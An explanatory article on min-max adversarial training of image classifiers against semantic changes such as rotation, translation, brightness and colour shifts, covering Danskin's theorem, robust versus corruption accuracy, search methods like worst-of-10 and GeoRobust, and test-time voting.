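# Min-max training against semantic image changes such as rotation, brightness and weather

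## From pixel noise to changes with a few parameters

An image classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The label depends on the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier with high accuracy on ordinary test pictures can still fail when an object appears slightly turned, in dimmer light or behind falling snow, although a person would give the same answer each time.

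Min-max training is a family of methods for reducing a classifier's errors on altered images. For each training image, the procedure searches the permitted changes for the one the classifier handles worst, then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered image. Researchers first developed the method for changes to individual pixels, usually too small to see. The same mathematics applies to changes described by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle, a contrast factor or an amount of snow. The literature calls these semantic changes or natural variation.

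### Ordinary training and adversarial training

Take an image x with its correct label y, and a network with weights w. The loss ℓ(x, y; w) is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest expected loss:

minimise over w: E( ℓ(x, y; w) )

The E stands for the average over the images and labels in the data. In practice, the computer takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Images that are close to x but not in the data do not affect these updates.

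Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the missing images into the objective. They let an imagined adversary add a perturbation δ to each image before the network sees it:

minimise over w: E( max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) )

δ holds one number for every pixel and colour channel, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The maximum norm measures size by the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ε around the image. Min-max formulas like this one go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

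CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes. The wider of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained models on the same task. The most robust classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under a stronger set of attacks. On average, the adversarially trained models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design.

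### The general problem

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the sum x + δ with a function G(x, δ), the transformation model, which returns the altered image. The adversary now chooses a nuisance parameter δ from a nuisance set Δ:

minimise over w: E( max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) )

If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, the formula describes the pixel-noise problem. If Δ contains only the value that leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to ordinary training. For rotation, G rotates the image and δ is the angle. Robey and colleagues give a three-parameter model for handwritten digits on a black background. G sets every pixel with a value of 12 or less (out of 255) to a background colour, and δ holds the red, green and blue levels of that colour. No such formula exists for snow, so G has to be a trained generator.

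A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the pixel adversary has 3,072 independent choices, while an adversary that rotates the image chooses only an angle. The rotated images lie on a curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of images. That curve may run very far from the original image while covering almost none of the space around it.

The maximum is inside the expectation, so each image has its own worst parameter. One photograph may be hardest when rotated by −27 degrees and another when rotated by +8.

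### How the two loops alternate

Nobody solves the general problem in one go. Training alternates between an inner search over δ and an outer step over w:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and, for each image, search Δ for the parameter δ⋆ with the highest loss.
3. Build the altered images G(x, δ⋆) and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to w, treating each δ⋆ as a constant.
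4. Move the weights one step against that gradient and begin again with a new batch.

The search has to be repeated whenever the weights change, because the worst parameter depends on them. For pixel noise, the usual inner search is projected gradient ascent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the ball. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each on CIFAR-10. Training this way takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs its own pass through the network.

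They also had evidence that the search works. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, it reached many different local maxima with similar loss values and no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but their gradient searches did not find one. This regularity holds for pixel balls but not for rotations, where gradient search often fails.

### Danskin's theorem and the outer gradient

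Step 3 needs a justification. The outer objective for one image is the worst loss

φ(w) = max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w),

and when w moves, the worst δ moves too. It is not obvious that one may differentiate as if δ⋆ stood still. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, settles when this is allowed. Suppose that Δ is compact (for a set of parameter values: closed and bounded), that the loss is differentiable in w for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with w and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, equal to the largest value of h · ∇ℓ over all the parameters that attain the maximum. If exactly one parameter δ⋆ attains it, φ is differentiable and

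∇φ(w) = ∇ℓ(G(x, δ⋆), y; w), with the gradient taken in w alone.

This is because, near w, φ equals the loss at δ⋆ to first order. The theorem does not require the loss to be concave or even differentiable in δ. Any method that finds the maximiser will work, including a search over a grid of angles, and this matters a great deal when G is not addition.

Real training violates the conditions. Networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative values by zero, have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues set this aside because, they argued, training almost never lands exactly on a kink. There may also be several maximisers. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst loss. Their proof correctly shows that the worst loss rises along the gradient, but this does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction.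 For example, |s| rises in both directions from s = 0. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst loss.

The inner search also usually stops short of the maximum, and this remaining violation has the largest practical effect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case, but that training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states that a seriously suboptimal inner solution can misdirect the outer step, but that practitioners often end the search early anyway.

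What goes wrong is easy to state. If the search returns some δ in Δ, then

ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ≤ φ(w).

Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the true worst loss, and that bound can fall to zero while the true worst loss stays large. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they replaced PGD with the fast gradient sign method, which searches in a single step. A wide CIFAR-10 network that they trained on one-step perturbations correctly classified 95.1% of test images perturbed the same way and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of those perturbed by seven-step PGD. They attribute this to overfitting, because the one-step search produces a very restricted set of altered images.

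Newer one-step methods delay the collapse to larger noise sizes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred classes), the one-step method N-FGSM stays within about a point of ten-step PGD training at three smaller noise sizes. At the largest, N-FGSM falls to 0.00%, while PGD training keeps 4.13%.

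### Why pixel balls miss natural changes

Suppose someone brightens a 32 by 32 colour picture by adding 0.1 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The picture only looks a little lighter. The change measures 0.1, or 25.5/255, in the maximum norm and 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, in the Euclidean norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the customary CIFAR-10 budgets for its public leaderboard, which are 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. The brightening is therefore more than three times the first budget and eleven times the second. The strongest uniform brightening within the Euclidean budget adds about 0.009 to each value, a little over two levels out of 255.

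Small geometric changes can also change pixel values a lot. Shifting a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the values along it by the full range from 0 to 1.

Enlarging the ball until the brightened picture fits inside is a poor remedy, because the larger ball also contains every other pattern of changes up to 0.1, and nearly all of these are noise that no camera or weather produces. The network has to withstand all of them. With ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports robust accuracies of 46.95%, 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48% as the noise size grows. Eventually the ball contains images with no content left. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. A family with a few parameters avoids this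 because it allows large changes in one direction and only small changes in all the others.

### Robustness at a point, robust accuracy and corruption accuracy

Let Δ(ε) be the nuisance set of size ε, for example all angles from −ε to ε degrees. A classifier is ε-robust at a labelled image (x, y) if it gives the label y to G(x, δ) for every δ in Δ(ε). The set includes the parameter that leaves the image unchanged, so a classifier that is ε-robust at (x, y) also labels x correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images at which the classifier is ε-robust.

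The size ε has the same unit as the parameter, so "robust up to 30 degrees" and "robust up to 8/255" describe different sets, and neither can be converted into the other. With two parameters, such as contrast and brightness, ε must be either a pair of widths or a single number on a chosen common scale.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, a worst loss below log 2 guarantees ε-robustness, because the correct label keeps more than half of the probability throughout Δ(ε). A higher worst loss does not rule out robustness, but a correct answer at the parameter with the highest loss is then not enough to guarantee it. With three classes, a network may give the correct label 40% and the others 30% each at that parameter, yet err at a parameter with lower loss, where the correct label gets 45% and the others get 50% and 5%.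 Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace weaknesses of adversarial training to this use of the loss as a stand-in for errors.

Robust accuracy can rarely be measured exactly. Croce and colleagues note that for norm balls the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so evaluators attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss failures, this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is looser when the attack is weak. Counting only the images proven robust gives a lower bound. Testing sample points from a nuisance set also gives only an upper bound. For example, testing each image at all 61 whole-degree angles between −30 and 30 leaves the angles in between unchecked.

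Everything above assumes that the label stays correct under every change in Δ, but the formula contains no check of this. When the assumption fails, training does harm, because the inner search looks for the parameters with the highest loss, and those tend to be the ones that have destroyed or altered the object. Robey and colleagues write their rotation model with Δ as the full circle, which suits objects without a fixed upright position. Applied to handwritten digits, it would train the network to label an upside-down 6 as a 6, while the same shape also appears in the data as a 9.

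Papers on natural variation often report corruption accuracy rather than robust accuracy. Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted images that a classifier gets right, averaged over kinds and severities of corruption. The best-known test set for it is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves report the mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption, they divide the classifier's error, summed over the five severities, by that of AlexNet, an early deep network, and then average the 15 ratios. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions such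 as fog from dominating the score.

The altered images are made before the classifier is trained, and nobody selects them to defeat it. Average accuracy on such images can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. If a classifier fails on every image at exactly one of the 61 angles, with the angle varying between images, its average accuracy over the angles is 98.4% and its robust accuracy is zero. In the RobustBench tables, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training scores 73.46% on corrupted images and 0.0% under Euclidean attack, although these two tests also change the images in different ways.

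Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the same distinction, but their formula for the adversarial case has the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, it describes one perturbation shared by all images. Robust accuracy as defined above is computed with the worst perturbation for each image, so it is never higher than the value their formula gives.

Their paper also reports that adversarial logit pairing, a defence trained in the maximum norm, substantially improved robustness to common perturbations, even though other researchers had already broken it as a defence against attacks. This qualifies the case against pixel balls. Some protection can carry over from pixel noise to natural changes, although the min-max formula for a pixel ball does not guarantee it.

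ImageNet-C has become a less informative test since its release in 2019. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images resembling its corruptions in LAION, a vast set of web images on which many current models train. Good scores may therefore reflect familiarity with blur and compression more than an ability to handle unexpected corruptions. In their comparison, recent models also have similar scores near the top of the range. The assumption that a corrupted image keeps its label is also less reliable at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object that the classifier is supposed to name.

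### A worked example with two pixels

Let the image be x = (0.6, 0.4) with label +1. The adversary chooses a contrast factor a between 0.8 and 1.2 and a brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives the altered image (0.6a + b, 0.4a + b). The classifier computes the linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, with bias c, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

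For an altered image the score becomes

a(0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂) + b(w₁ + w₂) + c.

Changing the brightness affects the margin only through the sum of the weights. The table compares two classifiers that look equally good on the unaltered image. Its last column gives the worst margin when each pixel can change independently by up to 0.2 (a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.2).

| Weights and bias | Unaltered | Worst contrast and brightness | Worst in pixel ball of radius 0.2 |
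|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), bias −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.3 |
| (1.5, −1.5), bias 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

With weights (2, −1), the adversary picks a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, which lowers the score to 0.64 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.06 and causes a misclassification. With weights (1.5, −1.5), the brightness term vanishes, so the adversary can only use contrast, and the lowest score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Perturbations in the pixel ball can lower either classifier's score by up to 0.2(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.6. The worst point in the ball is (0.4, 0.6), which swaps the brighter and darker pixels. No permitted contrast and brightness setting can do this, because multiplying by a positive factor and adding the same shift to both pixels preserves their order.

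If we add a second training image, (0.4, 0.6) with label −1, the task is to recognise which pixel is brighter. Changing each pixel by up to 0.2 can turn either image into the other, so no classifier can be robust to all such changes. A classifier can still be robust to changes in contrast and brightness.

Training starts from weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)). Both unaltered images have margin 0.3, so ordinary training weighs them equally and moves the weights along (0.6, 0.4) − (0.4, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.2). The sum of the weights stays at 1, so the weakness to brightness remains.

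Min-max training replaces each image with its worst-case version. The +1 image becomes (0.28, 0.12), and the −1 image becomes (0.68, 0.92) because the adversary chooses a = 1.2 and b = 0.2 for it. Weighting each image by the slope of the loss gives a step in the direction (−0.19, −0.38), so the sum of the model's weights starts to fall. It keeps falling towards zero, where brightness has no effect.

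When the weights sum to exactly zero, the gap in the corollary to Danskin's theorem affects this example. With weights (1.5, −1.5) and bias 0, every brightness shift gives the same loss, so the inner problem has a range of maximisers. If the search returns b = −0.2 for the +1 image and b = 0.2 for the −1 image, the step runs along (−0.24, −0.56). Per unit of step, the worst margin of the +1 image then drops by 0.45 while that of the −1 image rises by only 0.19, and the average worst loss goes up. If the search instead returns b = 0 for both images, which is equally correct, the step runs along (0.16, −0.16) and improves both margins.

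In this small case the harm is limited. Once the sum turns slightly negative, the adversary reverses its brightness shifts and the next step pushes the sum back up. With small steps, the sum zigzags around zero while the weights still make progress in the useful direction. Latorre and colleagues propose removing the zigzag by computing each step from several inner solutions together. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes their method as approximating the steepest direction from a finite set of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 the method raised robustness faster early in training. However, plain PGD training did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation (a rescaling of intermediate values), which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain.

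What can be proved about the alternation depends on the setting. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that both loops converge for two-layer networks on linearly separable data, after modifying the loss that the inner search maximises. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a linear classifier and an adversary that each respond optimally to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even though the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

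## Rotations and translations: why random trials beat gradient search

Rotating and shifting a picture takes only three parameters, so a computer can try values throughout the nuisance set, which is impossible for pixel noise, and check how much a faster inner search misses. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2019) did this on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

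Their nuisance parameter is δ = (θ, s, t), where θ is an angle and s and t are a horizontal and a vertical shift in pixels. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the transformation model moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + s

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + t

For example, with θ = 30°, s = 3 and t = −3, the rotation moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (8.66, 5), and the shift then moves it to (11.66, 2). Most pixels land between grid positions, so the program computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones (bilinear interpolation). The altered image then changes continuously with δ, and the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the three parameters.

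The nuisance set contains rotations from −30 to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size in each direction. The largest shift is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on 299-pixel-wide ImageNet images.

### Three searches over the same set

The gradient search is PGD applied to the three parameters instead of the pixels. It takes 200 steps, each one hundredth of the parameter's range. Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. The grid search tries 31 angles, two degrees apart, with each combination of five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 transformations. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. Lower accuracy means the search found more failures.

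| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, 775 points | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search found slightly fewer failures than a single random transformation, and on ImageNet the two were almost equal. The gradient helped much more on MNIST, but ten random draws still found more failures there. Anyone who tested the CIFAR-10 network by gradient search alone would conclude that it withstands these changes on nearly two thirds of the images, when the true share is at most 2.80%.

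A weak search can also rank networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, a network with min-max training against pixel noise scored far below the ordinary network under gradient search (33.24% against 62.69%) but slightly above it under grid search (6.02% against 2.80%). On MNIST, the pixel-robust network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one under gradient search (81.23% against 79.84%) but much lower under grid search (1.20% against 26.02%). An ImageNet network trained with random augmentation even scored slightly higher under gradient search (66.05%) than on unaltered images (65.96%), while grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

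Even 775 points leave gaps, because on ImageNet the five shifts in each direction are 12 pixels apart and much smaller shifts can change a prediction. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut slightly different crops from the same photograph, which imitates a small turn of the camera. With DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, about 6.5% of ImageNet photographs had a one-pixel shift that changed the predicted class, and the share rose to about 16% when the shift could reach nine pixels. The ImageNet network's accuracy over the whole nuisance set is therefore probably lower than 31.42%.

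### Why gradient ascent stops early

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The surfaces have many low local maxima, and gradient ascent stops at the first one it reaches. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search no direction. An ImageNet network can also fail over several separate ranges of angles. For example, it may fail at 12 and 25 degrees but not at 16.

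A shortage of steps does not explain the result. Each full step is one hundredth of the 60-degree range, or 0.6 degrees, so 200 of them in one direction would cover 120 degrees, twice the range.

For pixel noise, Mądry and colleagues had found many local maxima of similar height, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. This is plausible because the loss must fall off in every dimension around a local maximum, and the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions while the space of poses has only three.

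The comparison slightly favors worst-of-10, which tried ten random points while the gradient search started from only one. A gradient search that started from all ten and kept the highest-loss point it passed would do at least as well as worst-of-10. But it would need 2,000 gradient computations per image, while worst-of-10 needs ten loss evaluations. With that much computing, random draws could cover the set more densely than the grid does.

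### The chance that random trials find a failure

Suppose that a network misclassifies an image on a share p of the nuisance set. One random draw misses these failures with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one draw hits a failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share p that fools the network | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
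|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | 14 |

The formula does not depend on the shape of the loss surface. The chance of hitting a failure is the same whether the failures lie in one block or are split across a hundred small regions, so the many low peaks that stop a gradient search do not hurt worst-of-k.

The CIFAR-10 results also give an idea of how p varies between images. The ordinary network misclassifies 39.07% of random transformations. If p were 39.07% for every image, the network would classify all ten draws correctly for only 0.6093^10, or 0.7%, of the images. Measured worst-of-10 accuracy was 20.13%, so many images must have a much smaller p. For roughly 17% of the test images, the network classified all ten draws correctly even though it misclassifies at least one transformation in the grid. Engstrom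 and colleagues saw the same spread when they counted the failing grid points for each image, with most images failing on only a small part of the grid and a significant fraction failing on 20% of it or more.

### More parameters

A grid with 31 values per parameter has 29,791 points for three parameters and about 888 million for six. Engstrom and colleagues kept their grid to 775 points by using only five values for each shift. Even that is too many for training, since every image would need 775 passes through the network at every update.

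Random draws have no such built-in growth, but p may shrink as parameters are added. If a failure requires each parameter to lie in a particular fifth of its range, the failing share is 20% with one parameter, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. With three parameters, ten draws have only a 7.7% chance of finding a failure.

Wang, Xu and colleagues measured a mild version of this effect in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), using an ImageNet network with 74% clean accuracy. With rotation alone (up to 20 degrees), random draws and a grid search both reduced accuracy to 58%. With rotation, two shifts and a change of scale combined, random draws reduced it to 49% and the grid search to 46%.

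Their own tool, GeoRobust, also reached 46%. It builds on DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation algorithm whose name stands for "dividing rectangles". The search treats the nuisance set as a box and evaluates the network at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds and evaluates the centres of the new boxes. Next it cuts any box that could contain the worst case under some assumed limit on how steeply the network's output changes. In practice these are large boxes that the search has hardly explored and small boxes around the worst values found so far. The search uses no gradients, and it eventually cuts every box, so it cannot get permanently stuck at a local optimum. For one to four parameters, it took between 2.4 and 4.5 seconds per image on average.

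DIRECT still needs more iterations when there are more parameters. Wang and colleagues prove a bound in which the gap between the best value found and the true worst case shrinks with the number of iterations T as (T + 1)^(−1/n), where n is the number of parameters. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes about twice as many iterations with one parameter and 16 times as many with four. GeoRobust also uses the steepest slope it has found to estimate how bad the unvisited points could be, but this estimate is weaker than a proof. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses slope limits for formal verification over ranges of camera rotation.

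Wang and colleagues used GeoRobust to test 18 ImageNet classifiers, allowing up to 20 degrees of rotation, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes of scale. Several were vision transformers, networks that cut the image into square patches and compare them. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 41.2% for a standard vision transformer and from 80.2% to 34.6% for Swin, a variant that works in local windows. The best of the 18, a large BEiT transformer, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Models with more parameters were generally more robust.

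Gradient search has since failed outside classification too. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a system that works out an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A neural network marks the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. The adversary could roll the camera and change the contrast, and an error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure. An adaptive form of PGD did no better than random sampling with roll alone, and worse with contrast added. One test allowed up to 10 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4. The median error under gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust pushed it past 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

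Theau and Ducoffe blame the loss surface, which is plausible because their results match the earlier ones, but their set-up adds two complications. First, the usual solver has no gradient, so they ran the gradient search through a substitute that agrees with the original in typical cases but can be far off when the corner positions are bad. Second, they assign a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever the detector loses the runway. The gradient of a constant is zero, so a gradient search has no direction to follow there, and the jump to that value breaks the continuity condition that GeoRobust's guarantee depends on. The sample was also small, at 100 images.

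### Training on the worst of ten

For training, Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 as the inner search. On average, the worst of ten random transformations has a higher loss than 10/11, or 91%, of all transformations in the set, compared with half for a single random draw. Worst-of-10 therefore trains the model on hard transformations of each image, though seldom the hardest.

The table compares it with random augmentation over the same set.

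| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from simply training on rotated and shifted images, and the search adds another ten points. On ImageNet, random augmentation barely improves worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raises grid accuracy by 21 points. Random augmentation does raise ImageNet accuracy on a single random transformation from 63.39% to 68.60%, so testing on random transformations would have shown a clear improvement.

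The clean accuracies on ImageNet are harder to explain. Random augmentation lowers accuracy by ten points and worst-of-10 does not lower it, although neither procedure shows the network many upright, centred pictures. At least here, a network can gain robustness to rotation without losing clean accuracy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) prove a result of this kind for unlimited data in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*.

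Drawing the ten candidates from a larger range (rotations up to 40 degrees and translations up to 13% of the image size) raised grid accuracy to 71.15% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 50.23% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues expect a more reliable inner search to improve the results further.

Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Each image needs ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass, while ordinary training needs one of each. Training with seven-step PGD on pixels takes eight times as long as ordinary training. Worst-of-10 training is somewhat faster because its random draws need no gradients.

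Training against pixel noise is no substitute for training against rotations and shifts. The 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and the 1.20% on MNIST show this, as does a later result from Wang and colleagues. Under GeoRobust, an adversarially trained version of the ImageNet network Inception v3 kept 30.6% accuracy, and the ordinary version kept 28.2%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the two kinds of change exploit different weaknesses.

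Changing the network's design is an alternative for shifts, though not for rotations. Most image networks lower the resolution in stages by keeping only some of the values. Which values are kept depends on where the object sits on the pixel grid, so a one-pixel shift can alter everything that follows, an effect called aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) 7presents a vision transformer that filters out the fine detail responsible before each reduction and replaces the other components that react to position. It was tested on all 169 combinations of whole-pixel shifts up to six pixels in each direction. The original network, XCiT-Small, fell from 82.0% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures to 70.9% at the worst shift, while the redesigned one fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The new design needs no inner search, but its training took 487 hours instead of 69, a larger proportional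 increase than that of worst-of-10.

### Black corners, mirrored edges and wrapped shifts

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees inside its own frame leaves about 15% of the frame empty and cuts off the same share of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners with black pixels, so the networks may fail because of the lost content or the black triangles rather than the rotation itself.

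The low accuracy was not caused by parts of the picture leaving the frame. New networks trained on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, which kept everything in frame, still had an accuracy under grid search of only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was lower than without the canvas.

The filling itself matters a good deal. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 tests, a network trained with random augmentation and black corners scored 59.87% on a grid with black corners and 40.55% when mirrored image content filled them. Training with mirrored corners gave 41.46% and 53.95%. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% and 52.60%, close to the better figure in each case. Part of what the networks learn is evidently how to cope with one kind of corner. (The ordinary network scores 8.08% on the black-cornered grid in these tests and 2.80% in the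 main ones, so small differences between the two sets mean little.)

Shifts have the same problem at the edges. The figures for XCiT-Small above come from cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, which doesn't happen in a real camera. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network whose design guarantees robustness to cyclic shifts, and found that realistic one-pixel shifts still noticeably changed its internal description of the image in about one case in ten. Michaeli and Soudry repeated their test of the alias-free transformer with realistic crops, and it remained more robust than the other transformers they tried. A robust accuracy for rotations or shifts applies only to the particular G used, including how it treats the edges.

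### Voting at test time

The gap between random and worst-case accuracy suggests a defence that needs no new training. If the harmful transformations of an image are scattered among harmless ones, moving the image a little further will often undo the damage. Engstrom and colleagues applied several random transformations to each image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image size, and took the most frequent label. This requires one pass through the network for each transformation.

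On ImageNet, voting raised the grid accuracy of the ordinary network from 31.42% to 40.21% and that of the worst-of-10 network from 52.76% to 56.45%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. Combining voting with worst-of-10 training on the larger set gave the highest score on CIFAR-10, raising grid accuracy from 71.15% to 81.52% and clean accuracy from 91.00% to 93.40%.

Voting cannot repair a network that does badly on most transformations. It lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37% and raised its grid accuracy only to 7.85%. On MNIST it also lowered the ordinary network's grid accuracy, from 26.02% to 18.80%. An adversary may already have turned the picture by 30 degrees, and a further 15 during voting takes it to 45, beyond even the wider training range. This probably explains why, on MNIST, voting slightly hurt the networks trained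 on angles up to 30 degrees and slightly helped those trained on angles up to 40.

Newer test-time methods try to choose a view of the picture instead of drawing several at random. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop of the picture using only the pixels inside it, and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. A picture shifted by one pixel contains nearly all the same crops, so the method usually picks the same one, which leaves the output unchanged. The score need not relate to the object. With a fixed random filter as the score, the share of photographs on which DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.45% to 98.68%, but its accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%.

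*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a method closer to voting, leaving the transformer unchanged and averaging its predictions over several positions of the grid that cuts the image into patches. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) search over transformed versions of the image, much as an adversary would, but keep the one that large pretrained models rate as most typical. They report better robustness to rotation and other changes for CLIP, which matches images with text, and SAM, which outlines objects.

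## Brightness, contrast and colour, alone and combined

Two numbers are enough to recolour a whole picture, and random guesses at them can defeat a classifier on most images. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, worked in the colour space HSV. It describes each pixel by its hue (its place on a colour wheel that runs from red through green and blue back to red), its saturation (how colourful it is, with 0 for grey) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). The nuisance parameter is δ = (h, s). Every pixel keeps its value, and its hue and saturation shift by the same amounts:

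new hue = (hue + h) mod 1

new saturation = clip(saturation + s)

All quantities run from 0 to 1. "Mod 1" wraps a hue that passes the end of the colour wheel back to the start, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Hosseini and Poovendran expected people to recognise the recoloured objects because they tend to name things by shape rather than colour.

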